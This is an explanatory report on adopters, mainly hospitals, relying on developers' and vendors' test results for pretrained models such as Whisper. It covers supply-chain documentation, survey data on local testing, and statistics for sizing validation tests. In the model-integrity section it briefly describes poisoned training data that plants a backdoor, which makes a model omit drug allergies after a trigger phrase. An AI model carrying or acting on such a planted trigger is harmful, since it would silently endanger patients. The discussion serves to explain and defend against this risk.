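# Relying on other parties' test results for pretrained AI models, and what independent validation requires

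## What comes with a pretrained model and who has tested it

A pretrained model is an AI model that one organisation trains and other organisations adopt ready-made. It consists mainly of weights, which are numbers learned during training, often billions of them. Some developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download, while others keep the files and sell access through an online service. The adopter is the organisation that uses the model and is responsible for the results. The supplier is whoever provides the model to the adopter, and may be the developer, a hosting service or a software vendor that builds on the model.

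A pretrained model usually comes with test results that the adopter did not produce. Any buyer has to decide how much weight to give them, and that decision matters more in safety-critical use, where a wrong output can lead to death, injury or serious damage.

Test results often pass through several parties before they reach the people relying on them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual chain, in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it to a particular purpose, typically on cloud computers, and a user gets output from it. None of them has complete information. Users know best what they will do with the model and what happens if it fails, but they may never hear of limitations that the developer or deployer found.

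Developers can also choose from more than two million models on Hugging Face, the main public hub for downloadable models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which notes that the dependencies among them are poorly tracked. Once a model is in a product, it tends to stay there. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,988 releases of 323 open-source projects that build on pretrained models. Developers changed a model in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They may therefore have to rely for years on the test results that came with a model when they adopted it.

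### From the developer to the consulting room

Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights OpenAI has published, is a convenient example because many of the documents that accompany it from developer to user are public.

OpenAI ran the first tests. Its model card, parts of which appear on Hugging Face's *Whisper* page, reports 10 to 20% fewer errors than the previous large version and strong results in about ten languages. OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that accuracy varies with accent and dialect, and that the model can hallucinate, producing text nobody spoke. It recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly advises users to test the model in their own setting before deploying it.

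The Hugging Face hub carries the same weights as the original release but a different model card. According to a disclaimer on the page, Hugging Face staff wrote part of the card and copied other parts from the original. The page's sample code loads the weights as 16-bit numbers if the machine has a suitable graphics processor, and as 32-bit numbers otherwise. There are two methods for long recordings. One is up to nine times faster, and the other has a word error rate (the rate of wrong, missing or added words) up to half a percentage point lower. Two adopters can therefore download the same file and still run different configurations. A configuration is everything that shapes the output: weights, version, numerical precision, instructions, tools, filters and settings.

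Hosting services provide less evidence. ChatGPT wrote the summary in Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large-v3* catalogue entry, according to the entry itself. The summary keeps the 10 to 20% improvement but omits the hallucinations and the warning about high-risk use, though it refers readers to the original card for limitations. Microsoft's *openai-whisper-large* entry, for an older version, reduces OpenAI's recommendation against high-risk use to advice to use the model "with caution" there. NVIDIA's *whisper-large-v3* page offers a version that NVIDIA has optimised for its own software and describes as "ready for commercial use". The page gives no accuracy figures for the optimised version and refers readers to OpenAI's card, which describes the model before the optimisation. Such changes can matter. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) lists several that parties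 along the chain can make without the others seeing them, including quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (removing some of them) and new prompting strategies.

The rules for using Whisper also depend on how someone gets the model. An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare IT News that the company's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its paid service (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). Someone who downloads the weights gets only a recommendation against such uses.

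The software vendor makes the most changes. Nabla sells a tool that listens to medical consultations and drafts the doctor's notes. In *How Nabla uses Whisper*, Nabla (2024) explains that it trained its own speech model from Whisper on 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio and added a second stage that turns the transcript into a note. Software then splits the note into single facts, and a language model checks each one against the transcript and the patient's file. This is a sensible safeguard against made-up facts in the note-writing stage, but it offers much less protection against errors of this kind in the transcription stage, because a made-up sentence is already in the transcript and will pass as confirmed unless the patient's file contradicts it.

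The vendor also produces new evidence. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, reported that academic researchers had found 187 hallucinations by Whisper, OpenAI's model, in more than 13,000 short audio clips. Nearly 40% of the hallucinations were harmful or concerning. Within days, Nabla (2024) responded with *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine*. It had run its own engine, a retrained version of Whisper, on the same 187 clips, and human reviewers found no hallucinations in three passes. The result is encouraging for those clips, but they were selected because Whisper had failed on them. The retrained model could fail on others among the 13,000, so the test cannot yield an error rate. Nabla concludes, reasonably, that its product cannot be judged by Whisper's weaknesses. For the same reason, OpenAI's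 test results cannot establish the product's strengths, because they describe the model from which it was built.

Burke and Schellmann counted over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems that had started using Nabla's tool. Each hospital adds its own microphones, note templates and record software. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how staff at Stanford Health Care, which uses a rival product, worked with two outside companies so that a doctor could record in a phone app and find the draft split across four sections of the patient's record. No developer's test covers that arrangement. The audio needed for a later check may also be missing, because Nabla stores it only when the clinician opts in, the employer's policy allows it and the patient consents. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, another medical group had its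 clinicians audit random notes of their own, citing the difficulty of validating proprietary models independently.

### The documents an adopter may receive

A model card is a short description of what a model is, how the developer trained it, what it is for, how it scored and where it fails, but the developer may give little detail about the tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) graded 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on a scale of 0 (no evaluation), 1 (a vague mention), 2 (results without enough method) and 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers averaged 0.77, which is below the score for a vague mention, and outsiders averaged 2.64. The topics were social ones such as bias, privacy and environmental cost, so the numbers do not carry over to other topics such as transcription accuracy.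 Part of the gap probably also comes from the search method, because the researchers looked for outside papers on each topic, while a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out.

A system card covers a model and the parts around it, such as filters and tools. Developers now also use the name for the long safety-testing reports they publish with a new model. Both kinds cover the developer's system, which does not include the adopter's instructions, record software or users.

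A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark table lists scores on one or more benchmarks. In a table from Nabla's *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters*, Microsoft's commercial service got 12.1% of words wrong on general English speech, and a Whisper model that Nabla had retrained on English got 10.4%. On medical terms, the error rates were 21.9% for Microsoft and 22.6% for the retrained model, so a buyer who compared the two only on general speech would have picked the one that was slightly worse at medical terms. Only a third model, retrained on French and English together, had the lowest error rate on both. Reuel and colleagues note that such tables also tend to come with little context or statistical analysis, so a reader often cannot tell whether a difference like the 0.7 points on medical terms is meaningful.

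An outside assessor's report sounds like the strongest document of all, and it may be, for the question that the assessor was asked. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body of the leading developers, distinguishes confirming the developer's own tests, testing the same claims by other methods, and lending expertise that the developer lacks. The claims at issue concern extreme risks such as help with biological weapons. The Forum expressly leaves general performance out of its account, so a hospital that finds such an assessment in a system card has learned nothing about transcripts. Access is a further limit. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, observe that outside assessors mostly see only what goes into a model and what comes out, and argue that this view can miss weaknesses inside it, hidden backdoors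 included. (A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input.)

The last source is the security questionnaire, in which the supplier answers questions written by the adopter's purchasing or security staff. The questions typically cover encryption, access to data, staff vetting, certificates and what happens after a breach. The answers are the supplier's own statements, and they mostly concern the company and its computers, so a supplier can answer every question well and still sell a model that transcribes dosages incorrectly.

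### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) classifies assessments by who performs them. A first-party assessment is done by whoever provides the object under test, a second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control counts as a first party, as do people who invest in or promote the object.

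AI researchers use these terms more loosely. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) gives the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI's network of invited testers as examples of second parties. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the invited testers would be first-party to the extent that OpenAI controls their work, and the institute's classification would depend on whether it acts for users. In AI writing, "second-party" often means something like "outside, but by invitation", so it helps to check which sense a report uses.

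The label also depends on which object somebody tested, and along a supply chain the object keeps changing.

| Test | Object | Label under ISO/IEC | Someone else's test, to the hospital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's figures in the model card | Whisper | First-party | Yes |
| The academics' 13,000 clips | Whisper | Third-party | Yes |
| Nabla's run on 187 clips | Nabla's engine | First-party | Yes |
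| The hospital's own trial | The tool as installed | Second-party | No |

The last column can cause misunderstandings. To a developer, "third-party data" means results from an outside assessor, and the phrase suggests independence. To an adopter's purchasing or risk staff, it often means any data from outside their own organisation, including the developer's tests of its own model. A file note that the hospital "relied on third-party data" could therefore describe an independent study or a page from the vendor's website. "Supplied evidence" is a safer name for everything the adopter did not produce, because it implies nothing about independence. Even a real third party may have ties to the developer. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that some evaluators are paid by the companies they evaluate or sell them services.

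### Measuring a model and showing that it is fit for a use

Evaluation means measuring a model: someone runs it on chosen inputs and scores the outputs. Validation means showing that it is fit for a stated use. In ISO/IEC's definition, validation takes objective evidence that the model meets stated requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A score alone supplies neither the use nor the requirements. ISO/IEC keep a separate word, verification, for confirming that a claim about past results is true. Somebody who repeats OpenAI's tests and gets the same error rates has verified OpenAI's claim, and the hospital still does not know whether it can use the model. (Programmers muddy this further by calling the part of a dataset that they use for tuning the "validation" set.)

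Reported hallucination rates for Whisper vary widely. The 187 hallucinations in 13,000 clips come to about 1.4%, but Burke and Schellmann also spoke to a researcher who found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected, and to a developer who found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. Some of this difference must come from the audio, and some comes from counting by clip rather than by transcript. Suppose that a consultation is as long as fifty clips and that hallucinations occur independently in 1.4% of clips. The chance of at least one in a consultation is then 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about one half. The same measurement could therefore be reported as hallucinations in 1.4% of clips or in half of all consultations, and only someone who knows how the model will be used can say which figure matters.

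Requirements do similar work. In a hospital trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI-written notes scored 37.06 out of 40 for overall quality against 34.6 for clinicians' own notes, but slightly lower for accuracy, 4.67 against 4.83 out of 5. Whether the tool passed depends on whether the hospital had asked for good notes or for notes at least as accurate as before. (With eighteen pairs of notes the accuracy gap amounts to three points in total, too little to settle the matter either way.)

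The gap between a developer's tests and an adopter's use is widest for general-purpose models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that evaluators of a system built for one task know what to test and face a limited range of inputs, while evaluators of a general-purpose model resort to testing broad abilities such as reasoning. A developer cannot validate a model for a use it doesn't know about. For the adopter, independent validation means that people with no stake in the model's approval check it against one stated use.

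### Three parts of model integrity

To use this evidence, the adopter needs to know that it has the right model and the right facts about it. Model integrity means that the files are unaltered, the model has no planted behaviour, and the evidence about the model is true and applicable. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold, as three hypothetical failures at a clinic that runs Whisper in English will show.

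In the first case, a storage fault damages a few of the numbers that the model uses for Cantonese. Comparing file signatures would show that the file differs from the one OpenAI published. But the damage is accidental, and the published results for English still apply to the clinic's copy.

In the second case, someone slipped doctored recordings into the training data so that the model omits any drug allergy mentioned after a certain phrase. The clinic's model file matches the developer's exactly. The published error rates are accurate for ordinary speech, but they don't reflect these omissions because the phrase never came up in testing.

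In the third, the clinic downloads a genuine, clean copy of Whisper's "small" version, which has 244 million weights, but puts the results for the large version, which has 1,550 million, in its approval file.

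## Why companies rely on tests run by others

A clinic with the wrong test results in its approval file could discover the mistake by running a few dozen of its own recordings through the model and counting the errors. That would be a modest form of local validation, which means testing a model on the adopter's own cases in the setting where it will be used. Many adopters do this for only some of their models, or for none. The best figures on this practice come from American hospitals, because the US health department funds a regular survey that covers it.

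### How many hospitals test the models they buy

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports survey results showing that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records software in 2024. These models classify patients or give them a risk score, such as the chance of readmission. Among the 1,587 respondents that had such models, 80% had models from the company that supplied the records software. Of these 1,587 respondents, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on local data, but only 71% had tested all or most of them. For bias, meaning errors that fall more heavily on some groups of patients, the figures were 74% and 57%.

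Other researchers have drawn lower numbers from the same surveys. Nong and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy in 2023 and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias in 2024.

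| Analysis | Survey year | Models tested | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | At least a few | 80% | 73% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2023 | All or most | 63% | 44% |
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | Probably all or most | 61% | 44% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | At least a few | 82% | 74% |
| Chang and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 71% | 57% |
| Everson and colleagues | 2024 | All or most | 65.6% | 52.9% |

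Most of the disagreement comes from counting rules. Respondents could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models, and the researchers differed on which answers to count as testing. The Health Affairs figures almost certainly count only "all" and "most", because they are very close to the all-or-most figures for the same year. Reporters tended to leave out this detail. Healthcare Dive wrote that only 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy, which sounds as if 39% had tested nothing, but by the looser count only 20% had no test to report.

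Everson and colleagues also used the strict rule, but they included hospitals whose models run outside the records software. These hospitals make up about a tenth of their total. If few of them test their models, that alone would explain why their result is lower than Chang's.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" when asked about testing their models for accuracy, and 21% did when asked about bias. Chang and colleagues appear to have kept these answers in the total, which leaves only about 3% of hospitals that said they had tested no models for accuracy. The respondents were supposed to be the people who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If such a person has never heard of a test, it probably had little influence on how the hospital uses the model.

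Even a firm yes meant only that someone had evaluated the models with data from the hospital or its parent system. The question did not cover who ran the test, how many cases it used or whether the model did well, so a vendor's own trial on the hospital's records would count. The percentages are therefore best read as upper limits on independent validation.

Testing became more thorough between the two surveys. The share of hospitals that had tested at least a few models for accuracy hardly changed, while the share that had tested all or most rose by eight percentage points, so the gain came mainly from hospitals that were already testing some models. It also came from hospitals that belong to larger systems, where the share that had tested all or most models rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, that share went from 44% to 41%.

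### What keeps adopters from testing

Lack of access, the usual explanation, accounts for only part of companies' reliance on tests run by others. A company that uses a model through an online service has no access to the weights, and even model developers who publish the weights often withhold the training data. Without that data, the company can't find out whether it included the test questions, or how many of the training recordings had a Scottish accent. *From Release to Adoption* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) describes software developers reusing models as opaque components with little documentation. But a hospital can run a hundred of its own cases and compare the outputs with the right answers without having the weights or the training data.

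Local testing requires skilled staff and money to pay them. Nong and colleagues found that it was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a health system or had built their own models. Building a model and testing one require much the same skills, so hospitals that buy all their models are often the least able to test them. About a quarter of hospitals with predictive models got them only from their records vendor.

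Advisory Board (2025) summarised a poll of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm. The median hospital planned to spend 4.2% of its 2026 budget for IT quality or safety on overseeing AI. The figure was 2.3% in small hospitals and 6.8% in large health systems. Eighty percent of respondents said vendors' claims about AI were hard to verify without a formal oversight process.

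*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists further reasons that Nong's team offered. Hospitals may underestimate the harm a model can do, see no financial return in testing, or think that nobody requires it. These reasons are plausible, but they are guesses, because the survey had no question about why a hospital had not tested.

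Contracts can also restrict testing and the sharing of results. Some software licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results without the vendor's consent, and online AI services commonly prohibit attempts to get around their safeguards, which a serious test of those safeguards requires. A hospital that measures error rates on its own consultations is unlikely to break such terms, but it may not be free to tell other hospitals what it found. The hospital surveys did not cover contract terms, so it is unknown how much they contribute to the low testing rates.

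Companies also rely on others' tests to save time. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI (models that produce text or other content) in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Hospitals' own plans had implied that little more than half would. Hospitals that used any kind of AI used it for an average of nine of the sixteen purposes on the researchers' list. Because each validation covers one stated use, such a hospital would need nine tests. If each test took two months and they ran one after another, they would take a year and a half, and suppliers might have replaced several of the models by then.

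Downloaded models pose a slightly different problem, because the adopter's copy changes only if the adopter changes it. In the open-source projects that Banyongrakkul and colleagues tracked, developers mostly added new models and kept the old ones, so the number of models to test kept growing.

Adopters may also believe that someone must have checked a model that so many others use. Hospital surveys can't show how common this belief is, but studies of software developers give some idea.

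### How software developers choose a model

Research on this began in 2023, when Jiang and colleagues interviewed developers about how they reused models from Hugging Face. According to later researchers, the developers wanted to know where a model came from, whether they could reproduce its results and whether it would run in their own software. Jiang's team also reported missing information and differences between claimed and actual performance. Hugging Face was far smaller then, so the interviews are now mainly of historical interest, but both problems recur in later work.

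Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who reuse models from the hub and 50 people who publish them there. The reusers rated how important various kinds of information were when they chose a model. About 40% called the model's size critical, 38% its documentation and 26% its benchmark results. Only 14% said the same of download counts, and 8% of "likes". On the face of it, then, developers are not much impressed by popularity. (The survey reached only people willing to answer: about 5% of the reusers whom the researchers invited.)

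However, what developers do may differ from what they say. Ajibode and colleagues also found that when documentation is missing, reusers compare several websites, run their own tests and look to signals from the community, so popularity still plays a part. Documentation is often missing. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *PTMPicker*, collected 543,949 models from Hugging Face in early 2024 and found a model card with any content for only 253,561 of them, or 47%. Among those with a card, the median model had two downloads in the previous month and no likes. No developer can read that many cards. The hub lets developers filter models by task and sort them by downloads, likes or what is trending, so even a developer who doesn't care about popularity may see only the popular models.

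Companies that choose a model by its documentation also tend to end up with a popular one. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on the hub, found that popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Causation could run either way, since good documentation attracts users and a large following gives the publisher a reason to write more. Neither the length of the documentation nor the model's popularity is a test result. A download count records how many times people downloaded the file, and they may all have been reassured by the same number.

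Once a model is in a product, testing it becomes harder. In *Software Dependencies 2.0*, Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 401 open-source projects and found that 53% used more than one pretrained model. Developers adapted the models far more often than they used them unchanged, so the published scores were for slightly different models from the ones running. Only 21% of the projects documented their models anywhere outside the code, so a manager who wanted to know what needed testing would often have to read the source code.

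Faults found later are also slow to fix. In a 2025 study of 8,373 problem reports from 31 projects, Banyongrakkul and colleagues found that the 840 reports concerning pretrained models took significantly longer to resolve than the others. The same group later found that insufficient testing was one of the five main reasons developers recorded for changing their models. These developers often responded by adding a second model and comparing it with the first. This is better than no check, but two models trained on similar data can give the same wrong answer.

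### Models that cost nothing to download

A low price gives companies a reason to adopt a model before examining it closely. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight (downloadable) models. According to the two Republican chairmen, companies choose these models because they are inexpensive, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

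The details come from a few large firms. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one of these models summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Neither company had paid the models' developers or had a commercial agreement with them.

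This arrangement is cheap, but it leaves the adopter without a supplier in the ordinary sense. A paying customer can make test results a condition of the sale and complain if they turn out to be wrong, while someone who downloads a free model gets whatever the developer chose to publish. The developer also has no contractual duty to warn anyone about a fault found later. If a model costs $5,000 to run, a careful evaluation could easily cost more, and a manager who approved the $5,000 without much thought may balk at paying for the evaluation.

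The chairmen's report is a political document in favour of American alternatives, and it is better evidence of why companies chose these models than of how carefully they tested them. The committees reviewed the companies' internal evaluation records, so the companies evidently did some testing. Summarising support calls is also not a safety-critical use. The report's warning that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in a model's behaviour or security could apply to a model from any country.

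DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one model embedded in a larger system. A company in that position has less reason to test a model after adopting it than before, because if the model did badly, the company would have to spend six months replacing it.

### The case for relying on other people's tests

Relying on other parties' tests can still be reasonable, because developers and specialist assessors have equipment, expert staff and access that most adopters will never have. A hospital, for example, should not try to test for itself whether a language model could help someone make a biological weapon.

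Specialists can also collect more cases. Suppose a small rural hospital sees 20 patients a year with a certain condition and its model flags 16 of them, a detection rate of 80%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 58% to 92%. If a study of 1,000 patients with the condition at many hospitals also found a rate of 80%, the range would narrow to about 77% to 82%. If the other hospitals are reasonably similar, the small hospital can learn more about its model from their data than from its own.

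Repeating every test would also be wasteful. If an evaluation costs $50,000 and a thousand hospitals each run it on the same model with the same questions, they will spend $50 million to get the same result. It would make far more sense for one hospital to run the test and publish the result, or for all of them to split the cost of a single run at $50 each.

This argument holds for questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as how many drug names on a standard list a model transcribes correctly. But even many tests elsewhere may not show how well the model transcribes speech over the noise in a particular emergency department. A sensible adopter would rely on others' results for the general questions and spend its limited budget on those that depend on its own setting.

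### When everyone waits for someone else

Sharing test results works only if somebody runs the test. When the result will be available to all, each adopter does best if another one pays for it, which is the free-rider problem. In a simple version from game theory, called the volunteer's dilemma, the chance that nobody volunteers can rise as the group grows, so a model with many adopters may be less likely to be tested than one with few.

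Suppose that N adopters use the same model. Any of them can test it at a cost of c, and if at least one does, all of them learn about its flaws and avoid the harm. If nobody tests, each adopter loses L on average, which is more than c. Suppose also that each adopter skips the test with probability q. An adopter that skips it has an expected loss of L × q^(N−1), because it is harmed only if none of the other N − 1 adopters tests. The adopters are in equilibrium when this expected loss equals c, so q = (c/L)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that nobody tests is q^N.

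If a test costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, the results are as follows.

| Number of adopters | Chance that a given adopter tests | Chance that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Under these assumptions, each adopter becomes less likely to test a model as the number of adopters grows, and the drop is large enough to raise the chance that nobody tests it. A developer therefore has less reason to assume that a model is safe if it has a hundred users than if it has two.

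The assumptions are strict, and relaxing them can help. Real adopters differ in size, and one with a lot to lose may test the model even if the others don't. A hundred small hospitals could then safely follow one large hospital system if it publishes its results. Often it won't, because it gains nothing by publishing or its contract forbids it. When nothing is published, the small hospitals can't easily tell whether someone tested the model and was satisfied, someone found a fault and kept quiet, or nobody tested it.

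Groups within a single organisation could also rely on each other to test a model. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals had more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a quarter had four. They compare this with banking, where business staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model in turn. The system works well only if each group does its own check. The IT department may instead assume that the clinical committee has done it, and the survey cannot show which is more common.

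Dependence on one model also means that a single flaw can affect every user at once. If a hundred hospitals each use a different model, and each model has a 5% chance of a serious hidden flaw, then on average five hospitals will have a flawed model, and it is practically impossible that all of them will. If they all use the same model, the average is still five, but there is a 5% chance that all hundred are affected and a 95% chance that none are. The errors are also harder to notice, because a hospital that compares its results with its neighbours' will find the same mistakes.

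If someone discovers a flaw in a shared model, that discovery can protect everyone who uses it. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* recounts how outside researchers found that a sepsis model from Epic, the largest US vendor of hospital records software, was far less accurate than advertised. In the 2025 survey, Richwine and colleagues found that 53% of hospitals used Epic's records software and that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their records vendor. These hospitals don't all run the same models, so the figures show where exposure to a shared flaw could be concentrated, but not how large that exposure is.

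In open-source software the overlap is harder to see. A developer can download a model, adapt it and republish it under a new name, and a product built on the copy need not mention the original. Only 31% of the reusers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Two hospitals could buy from competing vendors and each take some comfort from the other's good experience, without knowing that both products derive from the same untested model.

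## How much evidence a safety-critical use needs

An adopter that tests a model itself has to decide how many test cases are enough. The number depends on what a wrong output would do, so the developer's scores can't determine it. A hypothetical hospital might use one language model for three jobs: drafting emails to patients about appointments, sorting reports of faulty equipment into urgent and routine, and advising doctors on drug doses. The weights and published test results are the same for all three, but on plausible assumptions the hospital needs 59 test cases for the emails and 2,995 for the doses.

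### From a harm to a tolerable failure rate

The hospital first defines the harm as something it can count, such as serious injuries from wrong doses. It then decides which outputs are failures. Putting an urgent fault report in the routine pile is a failure because someone may keep using a broken ventilator, while the reverse mistake only wastes a technician's time.

Next, the hospital asks whether a person or a device would catch the error in time. A pharmacist who checks each dose before it is dispensed can prevent an injury, but one who reviews the day's doses the next morning may only discover it.

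Finally, the hospital decides how much harm it will tolerate. It can't derive that limit from statistics, but it can use current practice as a point of comparison. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

The tolerable failure rate then follows from a division:

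tolerable failure rate = harms tolerated per year ÷ (cases per year × share of failures that nobody catches × share of uncaught failures that cause harm)

Suppose doctors ask the model 20,000 dosing questions a year, pharmacists miss a tenth of its dangerous errors, and one in twenty missed errors seriously injures a patient. If the hospital tolerates one such injury every ten years, the highest acceptable rate of dangerous errors is 0.1 ÷ (20,000 × 0.1 × 0.05), or 1 in 1,000 answers. The table gives invented but plausible figures for all three uses.

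| | Emails | Fault reports | Drug doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Patient gets a wrong date or time | Injury from faulty equipment | Serious injury from a wrong dose |
| Harm tolerated | 50 a year | 1 in ten years | 1 in ten years |
| Cases per year | 10,000 emails | 200 urgent reports | 20,000 questions |
| Failures nobody catches in time | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Uncaught failures that cause harm | 100% | 10% | 5% |
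| Tolerable failure rate | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Failure-free test cases needed | 59 | 149 | 2,995 |

The 149 fault reports must all be urgent, because only urgent reports can be misclassified in a dangerous way. If 4% of all reports are urgent, a random sample of 149 would contain about six urgent ones.

The share of errors that pharmacists miss is probably the least certain figure for the doses. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) lists over-reliance and "verification fatigue" among the risks of medical AI, and warns that such problems may develop over time and escape notice in testing or early use. If pharmacists miss half of the dangerous errors instead of a tenth, the tolerable failure rate falls to 1 in 5,000 and the hospital needs about 15,000 test cases.

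The hospital could measure the share of wrong doses that pharmacists miss by planting some in a simulated shift. If pharmacists catch 45 out of 50, they miss 10% in the trial, but with so few cases the true figure could be as high as 22%. A cautious hospital would use 22%, which gives a tolerable failure rate of about 1 in 2,200 and requires a test of about 6,600 cases. The miss rate in normal work may be higher still. A pharmacist who checks 80 doses a day from a model that fails once in 1,000 will see a dangerous error about every twelve working days, and will probably be less alert than someone who sees fifty in one shift.

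### Deriving the number of test cases

If a model fails on a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants n to be large enough that a model with an unacceptable failure rate would be unlikely to pass, which by convention means a chance of at most 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Equivalently, after n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

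For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 cases. To cut the chance of wrongly passing such a model from 5% to 1%, a hospital needs 4,603 cases.

A model that gets through all 2,995 cases without a failure may fail far less often than once in 1,000 cases. But the test can also reject models that are better than the hospital requires. A model that fails once in 2,000 cases, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a model that fails once in 10,000 would be rejected about a quarter of the time.

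Allowing one failure makes the test fairer to reliable models, but increases the number of cases the hospital needs to about 4,740. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases then passes about 92% of the time. The hospital should choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 cases and extends the test to 4,740 only if a failure occurs, a model that fails once in 1,000 cases gets a second chance, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

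If the supplier corrects the fault, the hospital should start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that running the corrected software for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. This is a particular concern with a language model, because retraining it on one kind of question can change its answers to others.

### Which cases count

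The calculation assumes that the hospital draws its test cases at random from those the model will face. Even then, the result limits only the average failure rate across all patients. Suppose newborns make up 2% of patients and the model gets their doses dangerously wrong one time in twenty, but never fails with anyone else. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000. A random sample of 2,995 cases would include about 60 newborns, and 60 cases without a failure show only that the failure rate for newborns is probably below 5%. If the hospital wants the limit of 1 in 1,000 to hold for newborns, it needs 2,995 newborn cases. Random cases also give no useful limit on how often the model fails when a backdoor is triggered, because they will almost never contain the trigger.

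The cases must also be independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 patient histories and makes 30 variants of each by changing the name, the wording and the order of the facts, for a total of 3,000 cases. If a history depends on knowing how kidney disease affects a certain drug, a model that understands this will probably pass all 30 variants, and one that doesn't may fail all 30. A standard correction from survey statistics divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per history and ρ is the correlation between their results. The 3,000 cases count as about 194 independent cases if ρ is 0.5, and as 100 if ρ is 1. With 194 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 65 instead of 1 in 1,000.

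The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every outcome is the same. The cautious choice is to count each history once, however many variants of it were tested. Variants are still useful for finding faults, since a model that changes its dose when only the patient's name changes is clearly faulty.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety-critical systems must be far more reliable than a dosing adviser. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has several critical systems.

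By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years.

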